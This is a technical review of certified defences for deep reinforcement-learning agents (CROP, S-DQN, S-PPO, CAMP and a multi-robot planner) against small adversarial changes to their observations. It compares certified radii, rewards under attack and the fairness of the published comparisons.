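The first version bounds the average. If J is the average reward with noise, H the number of steps, and Jmin and Jmax the lowest and highest scores the game allows, then

average reward under attack ≥ J − (Jmax − Jmin) √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

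In Pong, if ε√H equals σ, the formula subtracts 33.5 points, so an agent that wins every game 21 to 0 is guaranteed an average score of only −12.5. Wu and colleagues themselves call this bound too loose for practical use.

The second version bounds a percentile, usually the median. The median reward under attack is at least as high as the reward at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without an attack. When ε√H equals σ, this is the 16th percentile, so an agent that scores 15 or more in 84% of its noisy episodes will score at least 15 in at least half of them under attack. This bound doesn't depend on the game's extreme scores. However, a sample of 10,000 episodes gives very little information about the lowest percentiles, so at 95% confidence the method can't certify anything once ε√H exceeds about 3.4σ. For a 500-step episode, that limit is an ε of about 0.15σ.

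According to Wu and colleagues, these bounds do not hold against an attacker who adapts to the noise during the episode. Their proof of the percentile bound does not cover such an attacker, but the bound still holds. The policy smoothing theorem covers attackers who adapt, and it gives exactly the same bound when applied to the probability of beating each score with B = ε√H.

### A search through the actions an attacker could force

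The third certificate again applies to the agent that averages Q-values, but allows for some of its actions changing. For each observation, the radius formula can compare the best action with the third-best, the fourth-best and so on, showing how much the observation must change before each one becomes possible. For a given ε, the designer then knows every action the attacker might force at that step.

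The search starts with the episode as the agent would normally play it. Wherever ε is large enough to allow another action, the search branches, plays that action in the simulator and continues from the new state. When it has followed every branch to the end, the lowest total reward found is the certified reward for that ε. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and explores the extra branches. The output is a certified reward for every ε up to a chosen limit.

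This bound is an absolute minimum instead of an average or a median, and it holds against an attacker who adapts. But it applies only to one starting state in a deterministic game, and the simulator must be able to go back to earlier states. The number of branches can also explode. If an attacker can force either of two actions at 30 steps, there may be about a billion possible episodes. The search can skip a branch whose reward has already reached the lowest total found so far, but only if later rewards can't be negative. Wu and colleagues changed one game's scoring for this purpose, so that a lost ball counted as 0 instead of −1. (They name the game as Freeway, though only Pong has a ball.)

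The statistical confidence is another weak point. For each state the attacker can reach, the radius has a chance α of being wrong, and Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as (1 − α)^N for N such states. They used α = 0.05, which gives an overall confidence of 60% for 10 attacked states and 8% for 50. They argue that N is small in practice because real attackers can alter only a few observations, but their threat model allows an attack at every step, and the searches covered 200 steps of Pong and Freeway. This would be easy to fix, since doubling the margin Δ would be enough to cover 10,000 states with 95% overall confidence.

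### Results by game

Wu and colleagues did not train agents for smoothing. They took agents from nine existing training methods and measured how well each could be certified. Six of the methods were tested on all four tasks:

- standard DQN training
- training with weak Gaussian noise (σ = 0.005)
- adversarial training, with PGD attacks on half the frames
- SA-MDP, which penalises the network during training if a small change to the observation would alter the preferred action (in two versions, PGD and CVX, that estimate the worst change differently)
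- RadialRL, which trains on an upper bound on the loss under attack

The two smaller tasks also included CARRL, an agent that picks the action with the best guaranteed worst-case Q-value.

| Task | Best certified agents | Effect of the noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RadialRL up to σ = 1, then SA-MDP | Radii of robustly trained agents grow with σ, while those of the others stay low |
| Pong | SA-MDP (CVX) for single actions | Only σ between about 0.01 and 0.03 suits most agents |
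| Cartpole | CARRL as σ grows | Little difference between agents at small σ |
| Motorway driving | CARRL at small σ, RadialRL for reward at large σ | SA-MDP (PGD) keeps its actions stable over a wide range of σ |

The largest radii were in Freeway, where RadialRL peaked at 1.6 with σ = 1 and the SA-MDP agents passed 2.0 with σ = 4. Either radius would cover a change of 0.01 to every pixel of one frame. The radii in Pong had to be tiny because, with 10,000 copies, even an agent whose averages were at opposite ends of the range could not have a radius above about 2.25σ, or 0.07 at σ = 0.03.

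The agents divided the same way on clean reward. In Freeway, the standard agent and the one trained with weak noise lost reward quickly as σ rose, and their best setting was around σ = 0.1. RadialRL and both SA-MDP agents lost no reward even at σ = 4, which is four times the range from black to white.

That last result is suspiciously good. A radius of 1.6 at σ = 1 is possible only if the best action's average is in the top 16% of the range and the runner-up's is in the bottom 16%, and a single step in Freeway should rarely matter that much. Sun and colleagues later ran four differently trained Freeway agents with σ = 0.1 and no attack. All four averaged exactly 22.2 points, compared with 30 to 34 without the noise. The most likely explanation is that the noisy agents ignored the traffic and kept moving up, a policy that is easy to certify and still gets them across the road quite often.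 In Pong, the SA-MDP agent had a certified radius of 0.062 under the same noise, which is over three times the level that suits most agents, but it lost every game 21 to 0.

The tree search gave its best results in Freeway too. At ε = 1.2, RadialRL was guaranteed at least 2 points in 200 steps with σ = 0.75, but only 1 with σ = 1. Against a very weak attack (ε = 0.001), SA-MDP (CVX) was guaranteed at least 3 points with σ = 0.005, but only 1 with much stronger noise. In Pong, the search certified a reward above zero only for small σ and weak attacks.

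For many values of ε, the certified reward from the search equalled the reward under a PGD attack. The bound is exact in these cases because the true worst case must lie between the two rewards. However, such matches are more likely when scores range only from 0 to 3, and the searches in Cartpole and the driving task covered only 10 steps.

### What each guarantee tells an operator

The certified radius in Pong depends on the ball's position and direction. Wu and colleagues tracked it over two points of about 80 steps each. It was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, rose gradually after the opponent returned it, and rose steeply as the ball approached the agent's paddle. When the opponent missed and the ball left the screen, the radius fell sharply. This follows from the formula, because the right move has a much higher Q-value than the wrong one when the ball is near the paddle,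 but all moves have about the same Q-value when it is far away.

The actions that are easiest to change are therefore mostly the ones that matter least, so the smallest radius in an episode is a poor summary of how safe the agent is. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 0.05 per step, and in a 100-step rally the radius is above 0.05 at 90 steps and below it at 10. The 90 actions will not change as long as the rally follows the same course. But if the attacker changes one of the other 10, the paddle ends up somewhere else and the agent meets new observations, whose radii nobody has calculated. An operator cannot tell from the original radii whether the change will be harmless or the paddle will drift too far away to get back in time and lose the point.

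A whole-episode guarantee like that of Kumar and colleagues answers that question directly. But a guarantee of winning 74% of rallies doesn't help the operator decide whether to trust the move the agent is making now.

The per-action radius remains useful during an attack. If the agent calculates a radius of 0.05 from an observation that someone has altered by less than 0.05, the original observation also lies inside the radius, so the agent would have chosen the same action without the attack. An operator could set the system to hand over control or slow down whenever the radius falls below the expected attack budget. In Pong, this rule would trigger constantly while the ball was far away and posed no danger. Wang and colleagues later trained agents to increase their per-step radii.

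### The cost of each decision

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 passes through the network per decision to certify single actions, whereas policy smoothing needs only one. Each decision took between 2 and 9 seconds on the graphics cards of the time, so a 100-step rally of Pong would last between 3 and 15 minutes. CROP's whole-episode bounds also need only one pass per decision. Most of these bounds took under 3 hours to calculate beforehand, but the tree search took from a few hours to 5 days, depending on how many branches it had to follow.

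Using fewer copies makes the agent faster but weakens its certificate. Sun and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per decision for S-DQN with 100 copies and 0.01 seconds with 10. But with 10 copies and α = 0.05, the margin Δ is 39% of the network's output range, so an agent that averages Q-values gets a certificate only when the averages for its top two actions differ by more than 77% of that range.

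## S-DQN and S-PPO: measuring what the noise costs and training it away

In 2024, Sun and colleagues measured how much clean reward agents lose to smoothing noise and developed two training methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, that recover most of that loss. They first took agents trained with existing methods and added noise when the agents played.

The DQN agents played three Atari games, with noise of σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner. The PPO agents controlled two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper, with σ = 0.2. To average across tasks, the paper rescales each reward to between 0 and 1. Judging from the raw scores, 1 is the highest reward any agent earned in that task, while 0 is the lowest score in the comparison for the Atari games and zero reward for the robots.

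| Agent | Clean reward without noise | Clean reward with noise added at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| RadialDQN | 0.926 | 0.310 |
| SADQN | 0.949 | 0.345 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.253 |
| Plain PPO | 0.870 | 0.783 |
| RadialPPO | 0.658 | 0.617 |
| SGLD-PPO | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.895 | 0.869 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 0.720 | 0.601 |

Every agent except the plain ones had some training against attacks. The Radial agents use the RadialRL method from the CROP experiments, and SADQN and SGLD-PPO use SA-MDP. WocaR trains on an estimate of the worst-case reward. ATLA trains the agent against an attacker that learns alongside it, and PA-ATLA does the same with a stronger attacker.

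The plain DQN's average of 0.424 combines very different results. In Pong, the agent won every game 21–0 without noise but lost by an average of 20.8 points with it. Its RoadRunner score fell from 48,320 to 29,640, and its Freeway score from 34.0 to 22.2. The Pong result exaggerates how much smoothing hurts performance, because σ = 0.1 is far more noise than Wu and colleagues found suitable for that game. The Freeway result probably understates the damage, because the noisy agents seem to have ignored the traffic.

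ATLA-PPO is the only agent whose average reward rose. The gain came entirely from Walker, where its reward rose from 3,564 to 4,129, while in Hopper it fell from 3,577 to 3,278. A gain in one task is little evidence that noise helps ATLA agents in general.

### Why the DQN agents lost more

The DQN agents lost between 58% and 71% of their clean reward, while no PPO agent lost more than 17%. Sun and colleagues observe that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better, but their experiments can't show why, because the two groups also differ in their tasks, observations and actions.

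The type of action probably matters. A DQN agent picks one action from a short list, so a small error in its Q-values can change its choice from "up" to "down". The PPO agents set the force at each joint of a robot, so a slightly wrong observation usually produces a slightly wrong force. Errors in opposite directions at successive steps also partly cancel out. PPO agents also sample their actions at random during training, which gives them practice at recovering from small mistakes.

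The observations also differ. A Pong agent has to find a ball of a few pixels in a noisy image, while a robot's observation lists joint angles and speeds directly. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because plain PPO lost less than 1% of its clean reward under the same kind of noise on Humanoid, another simulated robot, whose observation has several hundred numbers. Training PPO on Pong would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include that experiment.

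### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of a frozen network

S-DQN leaves the original Q-network unchanged and trains a second network, the denoiser, to remove noise from each observation before it reaches the Q-network. The idea comes from *denoised smoothing*, a 2020 method for making an existing image classifier tolerate smoothing noise. The denoiser uses a design originally developed to remove Gaussian noise from photographs.

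Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent adds noise to its observation, runs the denoiser and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, to explore.
2. The program stores the original observation without noise, along with the action, the reward and the next observation.
3. It picks some stored steps at random, adds fresh noise to their observations, runs the denoiser again and calculates two losses.
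4. It adjusts the denoiser to reduce a weighted sum of the losses.

Let o be the original observation, made up of N numbers, n the noise and D the denoiser. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error in the cleaned-up observation:

reconstruction loss = ‖D(o + n) − o‖² / N

The temporal-difference loss depends on the error

η = r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(D(o + n), a)

where a is the action taken, r the reward, o′ the next observation, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The first two terms estimate what the action was worth, using a clean next observation, and the last is the Q-value the network gives it after denoising. The loss is η²/2 if η is between −1 and 1, and |η| − 1/2 otherwise, so that a few large errors do not dominate training.

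The two losses complement each other. A denoiser could erase the ball from a Pong frame and still have a very low reconstruction loss, because the ball covers few pixels. But losing the ball can change the Q-value a lot, which raises the temporal-difference loss.

When the trained agent plays, it makes several noisy copies of each observation, denoises them, finds the action with the highest Q-value for each copy and chooses between those actions by vote. The same vote determines the agent's certified radius.

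Training the denoiser took 300,000 frames and about 12 hours. Sun and colleagues compare this with 17 hours for RadialDQN and 40 for SADQN, but the 12 hours don't include training the Q-network that S-DQN needs to start from.

### S-PPO: training through the median

S-PPO has no denoiser. Because PPO agents tolerate noise fairly well, Sun and colleagues train the policy network itself with smoothing switched on.

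For each joint, a PPO network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws the force to apply. S-PPO runs the network on many noisy copies of the observation and takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations. These two medians define the smoothed policy, which the agent uses to collect experience during training. The rest is ordinary PPO. The program calculates the ratio ρ between the probability of an action under the updated smoothed policy and its probability under the old one, and minimises

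loss = −average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

Here A is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c so that no single update changes the policy too much. Since ρ depends on the medians, the network learns to produce outputs whose median is a good action despite the noise. After training, the agent uses the median of the means as its action rather than sampling one at random.

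The median suits this purpose because a few wild outputs hardly affect it. It also provides a certificate for continuous actions, where a certified radius is no use because even a tiny change to the observation alters the force slightly. If σ = 0.2 and an attacker changes an observation by at most 0.1 in ℓ2, the median force stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forces the network outputs for noisy copies of the original observation. With only 100 copies, allowing for sampling error widens this range to roughly the 21st to 79th percentiles.

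The training generally narrowed these bounds. For a given attack budget, the plain S-PPO agent's range of possible actions was 42% narrower in Walker and 61% narrower in Hopper than that of plain PPO with noise added at run time. However, S-PPO training slightly widened the range for the Radial version in Walker.

### Clean reward after training

S-DQN raised the plain DQN agent's clean reward from 0.424 to 0.989, almost its level without noise. It scored 20.4 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 47,480 in RoadRunner. With a RadialDQN network behind the denoiser, clean reward was 0.929, compared with 0.310 for RadialDQN with noise but no denoiser.

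These results depend on the choice of noise level, and Sun and colleagues chose one for each game. They also tested the same four levels in all three games. The last column applies the scale from the first table to their scores:

| Smoothing noise σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 45,180 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | 33.6 | 47,480 | 0.99 |
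| 0.10 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 39,200 | 0.93 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 16,860 | 0.69 |

Up to a certain noise level, the denoiser recovers nearly all of the performance lost to the noise. Above that level, the noise destroys information that no denoiser can restore. This limit is lower in RoadRunner than in Pong. However, weaker noise also gives less protection against attacks. At an attack budget of 0.03 per pixel, the Freeway agent scored 0 with σ = 0.01, 6.8 with σ = 0.05 and 28.0 with σ = 0.1.

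Plain S-PPO had a clean reward of 0.929, higher than the 0.870 that plain PPO earned without any noise. The S-PPO version of ATLA reached 0.989. This does not mean that training with noise generally improves an agent. WocaR-PPO fell from 0.895 to 0.745, mostly because its Hopper reward dropped from 3,652 to 2,335. Results on three more robots were also mixed:

| Robot | Plain PPO, no noise | Plain PPO, noise at run time | S-PPO |
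|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4,913 | 4,875 | 6,956 |
| Ant | 6,141 | 6,106 | 5,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 | 5,272 | 5,140 |

In Ant and HalfCheetah, S-PPO reduced clean reward more than adding noise to the existing agent did, but its agents were far more robust. Under one of the attacks in Ant, S-PPO scored 4,466, while plain PPO with noise scored 942.

Compared with agents that had noise added only at run time, the approach raised both clean reward and reward under attack, at least on average. A later paper, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), credits it with both gains. But the plain S-DQN agent's training only restored the clean reward lost to the noise, and did not raise it above the plain DQN's.

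### An attack designed for smoothed agents

The standard PGD attack looks for a change that would mislead the network on the original observation. A smoothed agent never acts on that observation, so the change often stops working once the agent adds its noise. Sun and colleagues adapted the attack to take the noise and the denoiser into account. They compared the two versions on the plain S-DQN agent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 per step:

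| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | PGD adapted to smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The Freeway agent kept 94% of its reward under standard PGD but only 19% under the adapted attack, so testing with standard PGD alone would overstate its robustness. On average over the three games, standard PGD removed 24% of the reward and the adapted version removed 62%. Adapting PA-AD, a stronger attack that uses reinforcement learning to decide how to mislead the agent, raised the average loss only from 48% to 55%. For S-PPO agents, adapting the attacks made no clear difference.

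This casts doubt on some earlier claims of robustness. Wu and colleagues tested their smoothed agents with standard PGD, so the rewards they measured under attack may be too high. Their certificates are unaffected because they do not depend on any attack. The criticism does not apply to Kumar and colleagues, who had already used an attack that averaged over the agent's noise. The adapted attack may not be the strongest possible, since it uses only one draw of noise at each search step.

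### Reward under attack

Sun and colleagues used the adapted version of PGD against all smoothed DQN agents and the standard version against the others. The averages, on the same scale as before, were:

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN, noise at run time | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
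| RadialDQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.210 |
| RadialDQN, noise at run time | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.264 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN (plain) | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.377 |
| S-DQN (plain, adversarially trained) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.886 | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| S-DQN with a RadialDQN network | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.735 |

An average of about 0.21 is worse than it looks, because an agent gets that much by losing everything in Pong and RoadRunner and scoring 21 or 22 in Freeway, which takes little skill.

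Adding noise to an agent not trained for it gave almost no protection. The plain S-DQN agent did much better, but RadialDQN, which has no smoothing, beat it at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. RadialDQN's lead came from RoadRunner, where the plain S-DQN agent's score fell to 3,460 at a budget of 0.02 and to 0 at 0.03. In Pong, the plain S-DQN agent still won by 18.4 points at a budget of 0.05, while RadialDQN lost every game.

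Combining the two approaches gave the best results. At a budget of 0.05, S-DQN with a RadialDQN network kept 79% of its clean reward. With an SADQN network it did even better in RoadRunner, scoring 27,160 against 13,020. Each DQN figure averages only five games, so small differences between agents mean little.

The PPO agents faced four attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075. The table gives each agent's average reward under whichever attack hurt it most:

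| Training method | No smoothing | Noise at run time only | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.226 |
| Radial | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.262 |
| SGLD | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.604 |
| WocaR | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.531 |
| ATLA | 0.175 | 0.182 | 0.449 |
| PA-ATLA | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.234 |

Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents with each method and reported a typical one's results over 50 episodes, so these figures are more reliable than those for DQN. S-PPO improved every method, more than doubling the worst reward for SGLD and ATLA but barely changing it for PA-ATLA.

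How robust an agent appears can depend heavily on which attack is used to test it. In Humanoid, S-PPO earned 6,785 under the "optimal" attack, close to its clean reward of 6,956, but only 265 under PA-AD. In Walker, the "optimal" attack even raised the ATLA version's reward, from 4,897 to 5,010.

### Certified reward

Sun and colleagues also calculated certified rewards, using the same kind of percentile bound as CROP. The certificates below are for the median reward of the two plain agents, over episodes of 2,500 steps, with ε measured in ℓ2:

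| Game | DQN with noise at run time, ε = 0.001 | Same agent, ε = 0.005 | S-DQN, ε = 0.001 | Same agent, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | −21 | 18 | 14 |
| Freeway | 13 | 9 | 31 | 28 |
| RoadRunner | 500 | 0 | 32,215 | 18,001 |

The improvement is large, but the certificates cover very weak attacks. The smallest budget in the attack experiments is 0.01 per pixel, which allows an ℓ2 change of 0.84 to a frame, about 170 times the largest budget in the table.

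The published RoadRunner figure for ε = 0.005 is essentially the lowest score in the test, not a real certificate. At that ε, the episode budget is 0.25, or five times σ, so the bound depends on a reward that fewer than one noisy episode in three million would fall below. The designer played only 1,000 episodes, too few to estimate that reward.

The certificates also apply only to an agent that uses a single noisy copy per decision, as in policy smoothing, not to the agent that votes. An attacker's change shifts every copy at once, so the proof extends to a vote only with a much weaker guarantee.

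S-PPO usually improved the certificates as well. In Walker, with a budget of 0.01 per step, the SGLD version was guaranteed a median reward of 4,420, compared with 1,839 for the same method with noise added only at run time. In Hopper, however, WocaR's certificate fell from 1,473 to 1,360.

### How many copies an agent needs

Voting and taking medians both require several passes through the network for each decision. Sun and colleagues measured the time and the clean reward for different numbers of copies:

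| Noisy copies | S-DQN in Pong: seconds per decision | S-DQN in Pong: clean reward | S-PPO in Walker: seconds per decision | S-PPO in Walker: clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0042 | 18.2 | 0.0019 | 4,654 |
| 5 | 0.0092 | 20.4 | 0.0022 | 4,593 |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 20.6 | 0.0026 | 4,442 |
| 100 | 0.1154 | 21.0 | 0.0094 | 4,552 |

Five copies are enough for good clean reward in Pong, and one is enough in Walker. Pong runs at 60 frames a second, and agents usually choose an action every four frames, which leaves about 0.067 seconds per decision. S-DQN could therefore play in real time with 10 copies but not with 100. S-DQN's certified radii were calculated with 100 copies, so an agent could not calculate them while playing at full speed.

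### Whether the comparison was fair

Sun and colleagues say that their agents with noise added at run time reproduce policy smoothing and CROP, and that both methods smooth an agent only after training. They report taking existing agents, such as RadialDQN, and adding noise without further training.

For CROP this is broadly right, because Wu and colleagues used agents trained with existing methods. The 2024 comparison leaves out one agent that was trained with very weak noise, but that agent would probably not have performed well under noise 20 times stronger.

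That claim is wrong for policy smoothing, because Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well as at run time. Wang and colleagues, who developed another training method for smoothed DQN agents in 2025, describe training with Gaussian noise as the usual practice for certified agents. The 2024 paper also lists policy smoothing as a method for PPO with no DQN version, but Kumar and colleagues used DQN for three of their four tasks and did not use PPO.

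The fall from 1.000 to 0.424 therefore measures the effect of adding noise to a DQN agent that was never trained with it, rather than the effect of policy smoothing as originally designed. The same problem affects the claim that S-DQN scores 2.52 times as much as the best earlier smoothed agent under PA-AD. That earlier agent was RadialDQN, smoothed with noise it had not been trained on, and it lost every game of Pong even without an attack.

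Sun and colleagues also trained S-DQN without its denoiser. The agent lost every Pong game 21 to 0, scored nothing in Freeway and earned 960 in RoadRunner, and they conclude that learning is hard without a denoiser. But a plain DQN with noise and no extra training scored 22.2 in Freeway and 29,640 in RoadRunner. The extra training had made the network worse, which suggests that the training run failed and is weak evidence of what noise-trained agents can do. S-DQN trains for 300,000 frames, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained their Pong and Freeway agents for 10 million steps. They could not have obtained their certificates for one-round Pong if their agents had been unable to play through the noise.

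A fair comparison would train an ordinary DQN with the same noise from the start, for the combined training time of S-DQN and its Q-network, and then test both agents against the same attack. S-PPO needs a similar control, an ordinary PPO agent trained on one noisy copy of each observation, to show how much of its improvement comes from the median and how much from training with noise.

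## CAMP and a multi-robot planner: two ways to train for smoothing

S-DQN and S-PPO train an agent to act well despite noise, but their losses have no term that favours a stronger certificate. Wang and colleagues added one in January 2025. Their method, CAMP (certified-radius-maximizing policy), trains DQN agents that keep adding noise when they play, so the policy smoothing guarantee on total reward applies to them. They argue that plain noise training, as used by Kumar and colleagues, loses too much certified reward as the attack budget grows. In the slides for their USENIX Security talk, they say this trade-off "prohibits the deployment" of provably robust agents.

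In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) used a similar term to train a team of robots but deployed the policy without noise, so it had no certificate.

### Turning a radius into a training objective

The idea comes from image classification. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, trained smoothed classifiers to have a large certified radius. Training needs a gradient, and counting votes does not provide one, because a tiny adjustment to the network usually changes no votes at all. Zhai and colleagues therefore replaced each vote with the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, which change smoothly. They also stopped pushing once the radius reached a target, because Φ⁻¹ is extremely steep near 0 and 1 and would otherwise produce enormous gradients. The result is a hinge loss:

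loss = λ · max(0, target radius − radius)

The weight λ sets the strength of the term. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the method raised accuracy on unaltered images from 57% to 64% compared with noise training alone, and accuracy with a certified radius of at least 1 from 37% to 43%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a larger λ improved certified accuracy at large radii but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

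For a policy, the quantity to maximise is the largest episode budget at which the certified reward stays above some target T. Designers normally find it by trial and error, which gives no gradient. Wang and colleagues replaced the search with a looser bound that has a formula. If J is the average reward with noise and no attack, and Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible rewards, the average stays at or above T as long as

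B ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹((J − Jmin)/(Jmax − Jmin)) − Φ⁻¹((T − Jmin)/(Jmax − Jmin))]

Suppose a Cartpole agent can earn between 0 and 200 points and averages 190 with noise. It is guaranteed an average of at least 150 for budgets up to 0.97σ. If it averages 170 with noise, the limit falls to 0.36σ.

Wang and colleagues then break the problem into single steps. An attack can lower the reward only by changing actions, so CAMP tries to make each action harder to change. By CROP's formula, the radius for one action grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂. CAMP's extra loss widens that gap:

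loss = λ · max(0, η − (Q₁ − Q₂))

The target gap η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current training batch, so it adapts to each game's scoring. The loss needs only one noisy copy of each observation, whereas estimating the radius would need many.

The gap is an imperfect substitute for the reward certificate because the loss treats every step the same, including those in Pong where the choice of move hardly matters.

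Adding this term to ordinary DQN training made it unstable. Widening the gap can inflate the highest Q-value, and DQN uses the highest Q-value at the next step in its training target, so the error compounds. CAMP avoids this by training two networks. A reference network learns the game with noise in the usual way. A second network, the one to be deployed, learns to copy the reference's preferences between actions, and only its loss includes the gap term. Copying keeps its gaps close to the reference's, while λ controls how strongly the gap term widens them. For the Atari games, Wang and colleagues trained the reference for 10 million steps, froze it, and trained a copy for another million.

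### What CAMP gained

The experiments compare CAMP with plain noise training and with NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights. Wang and colleagues trained all agents with the same noise levels and used policy smoothing to certify each one from 10,000 games. NoisyNet did worse than plain noise training, so the table leaves it out. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Smoothing noise σ | Where CAMP's certified reward improved most |
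|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one frame as input | 0.2 to 1.0 | Budgets of 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Cartpole, five frames as input | 0.2 to 1.0 | Doubled at σ = 0.4 for budgets of 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Motorway driving | 0.4 to 2.0 | Large gains at every noise level |
| One-round Pong | 0.05 and 0.1 | Budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | Budgets of 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Bank Heist (an Atari game) | 0.05 and 0.1 | Budgets up to 0.30 |

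The headline claim of "up to twice" the certified reward comes from the doubling in Cartpole. Much of that doubling is probably due to better play under noise rather than greater resistance to attack. CAMP's guarantee cannot exceed 200 points, so the noise-trained agent's guarantee at a budget of 0.2 was at most 100. By the reward theorem, that agent averaged at most about 140 points under noise without an attack.

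The gains in the Atari games were smaller, and the budgets were tiny. Tekgul and Marchal's attack changes a single new frame by 0.84 in ℓ2 norm, about twice the largest budget in the table for a whole game.

Wang and colleagues report clean reward with the noise on only in plots. In Cartpole with stronger noise, the plots show CAMP agents reaching higher rewards earlier in training than agents with plain noise training. Their table covers agents trained without noise, where CAMP made little difference. CAMP scored 195.8 in five-frame Cartpole, against 199.5 for ordinary training, and won 91% of Pong rounds, against 90%. These results, from 100 games each, show that the gap term does little harm by itself, but they do not measure how much reward is lost to smoothing.

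CAMP agents were also more robust to PGD and a variant that adapts its step size. In the driving task, every agent without CAMP lost a lot of reward at budgets of 0.4 and above, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. However, these attacks use their budget from the first step instead of reserving it for the steps where it would do the most damage.

Varying λ from 0.5 to 16 in Cartpole mostly made no difference to the certificates, but they got worse when a small λ was combined with strong noise or a large λ with weak noise. Wang and colleagues did not test λ = 0, which would keep the two networks and the copying but remove the gap term. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from wider gaps and how much from copying.

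To check whether the gaps widened, the CAMP paper measures the smallest gap in 10,000 games. It was zero for the other methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. Discounted rewards in Cartpole can add up to about 87, so a gap of 0.0002 corresponds to a certified radius of a few millionths. The average gap, or the gap at moments when the action matters, would have been more informative.

CAMP roughly doubled training time in most tasks (from 13 to 28 GPU-hours in Pong, for example) but adds nothing to the time per decision. It works only for agents that choose from a list of actions. Wang and colleagues mention S-DQN but do not compare CAMP with it, so it is unclear which method gives the better certificate for the same clean reward.

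### A team of robots without run-time noise

In multi-agent path finding, several robots must reach their destinations on a shared grid without colliding. Ahmed used an 8 by 8 grid with four robots, each controlled by a copy of the same PPO policy. Each robot sees only the 5 by 5 area around it, as three layers of zeros and ones marking obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. It can wait or move in one of four directions. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps. An attack on one robot can harm the rest, because a robot that turns the wrong way may block its neighbours.

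Ahmed's first method, Adv-PPO, is adversarial training. It attacks 30% of the training observations, using gradients from a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attacker learned alongside the policy instead, the policy soon stopped exploring. The loss also penalises changes in the policy's action probabilities under weak random noise or the worst small perturbation the program can find. Ahmed keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack in validation, rather than the one with the highest clean reward.

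The second method continues training from the best Adv-PPO policy and adds the hinge loss from *MACER*, with σ = 0.10, a target radius of 0.20 and four noisy copies per observation. The hinge loss has to have a small weight, because at 0.30 or more the policy became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. Ahmed therefore used 0.05 and increased PPO's usual bonus for varied actions.

Ahmed also tried adding the radius term after training, by teaching a new policy from recorded episodes of an existing one. The table gives the success rate without an attack, the average rate over 21 kinds and strengths of attack or sensor fault, and the rate in the worst of these. All the rates were measured without run-time noise.

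| Training | Clean success | Average under attack | Worst case | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Radius term only, added afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adv-PPO, radius term added afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO, radius term during training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

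Both main methods kept almost all of the clean success rate. Each test used 30 episodes with four robots, so the difference between 95.8% and 96.7% is one robot in one episode. The last row averages three training runs, whose worst cases ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%.

The improvement in the last row may not be due to the radius term. The additional training also attacked more of the observations (40% instead of 30%) and used the larger bonus for varied actions, and Ahmed does not report the same training without the radius term. The published formula for the radius term counts votes, which Zhai and colleagues had avoided because votes give no gradient. The code presumably calculates the term differently, since a term with no gradient could not have stopped the policy exploring, as this one did at high weights.

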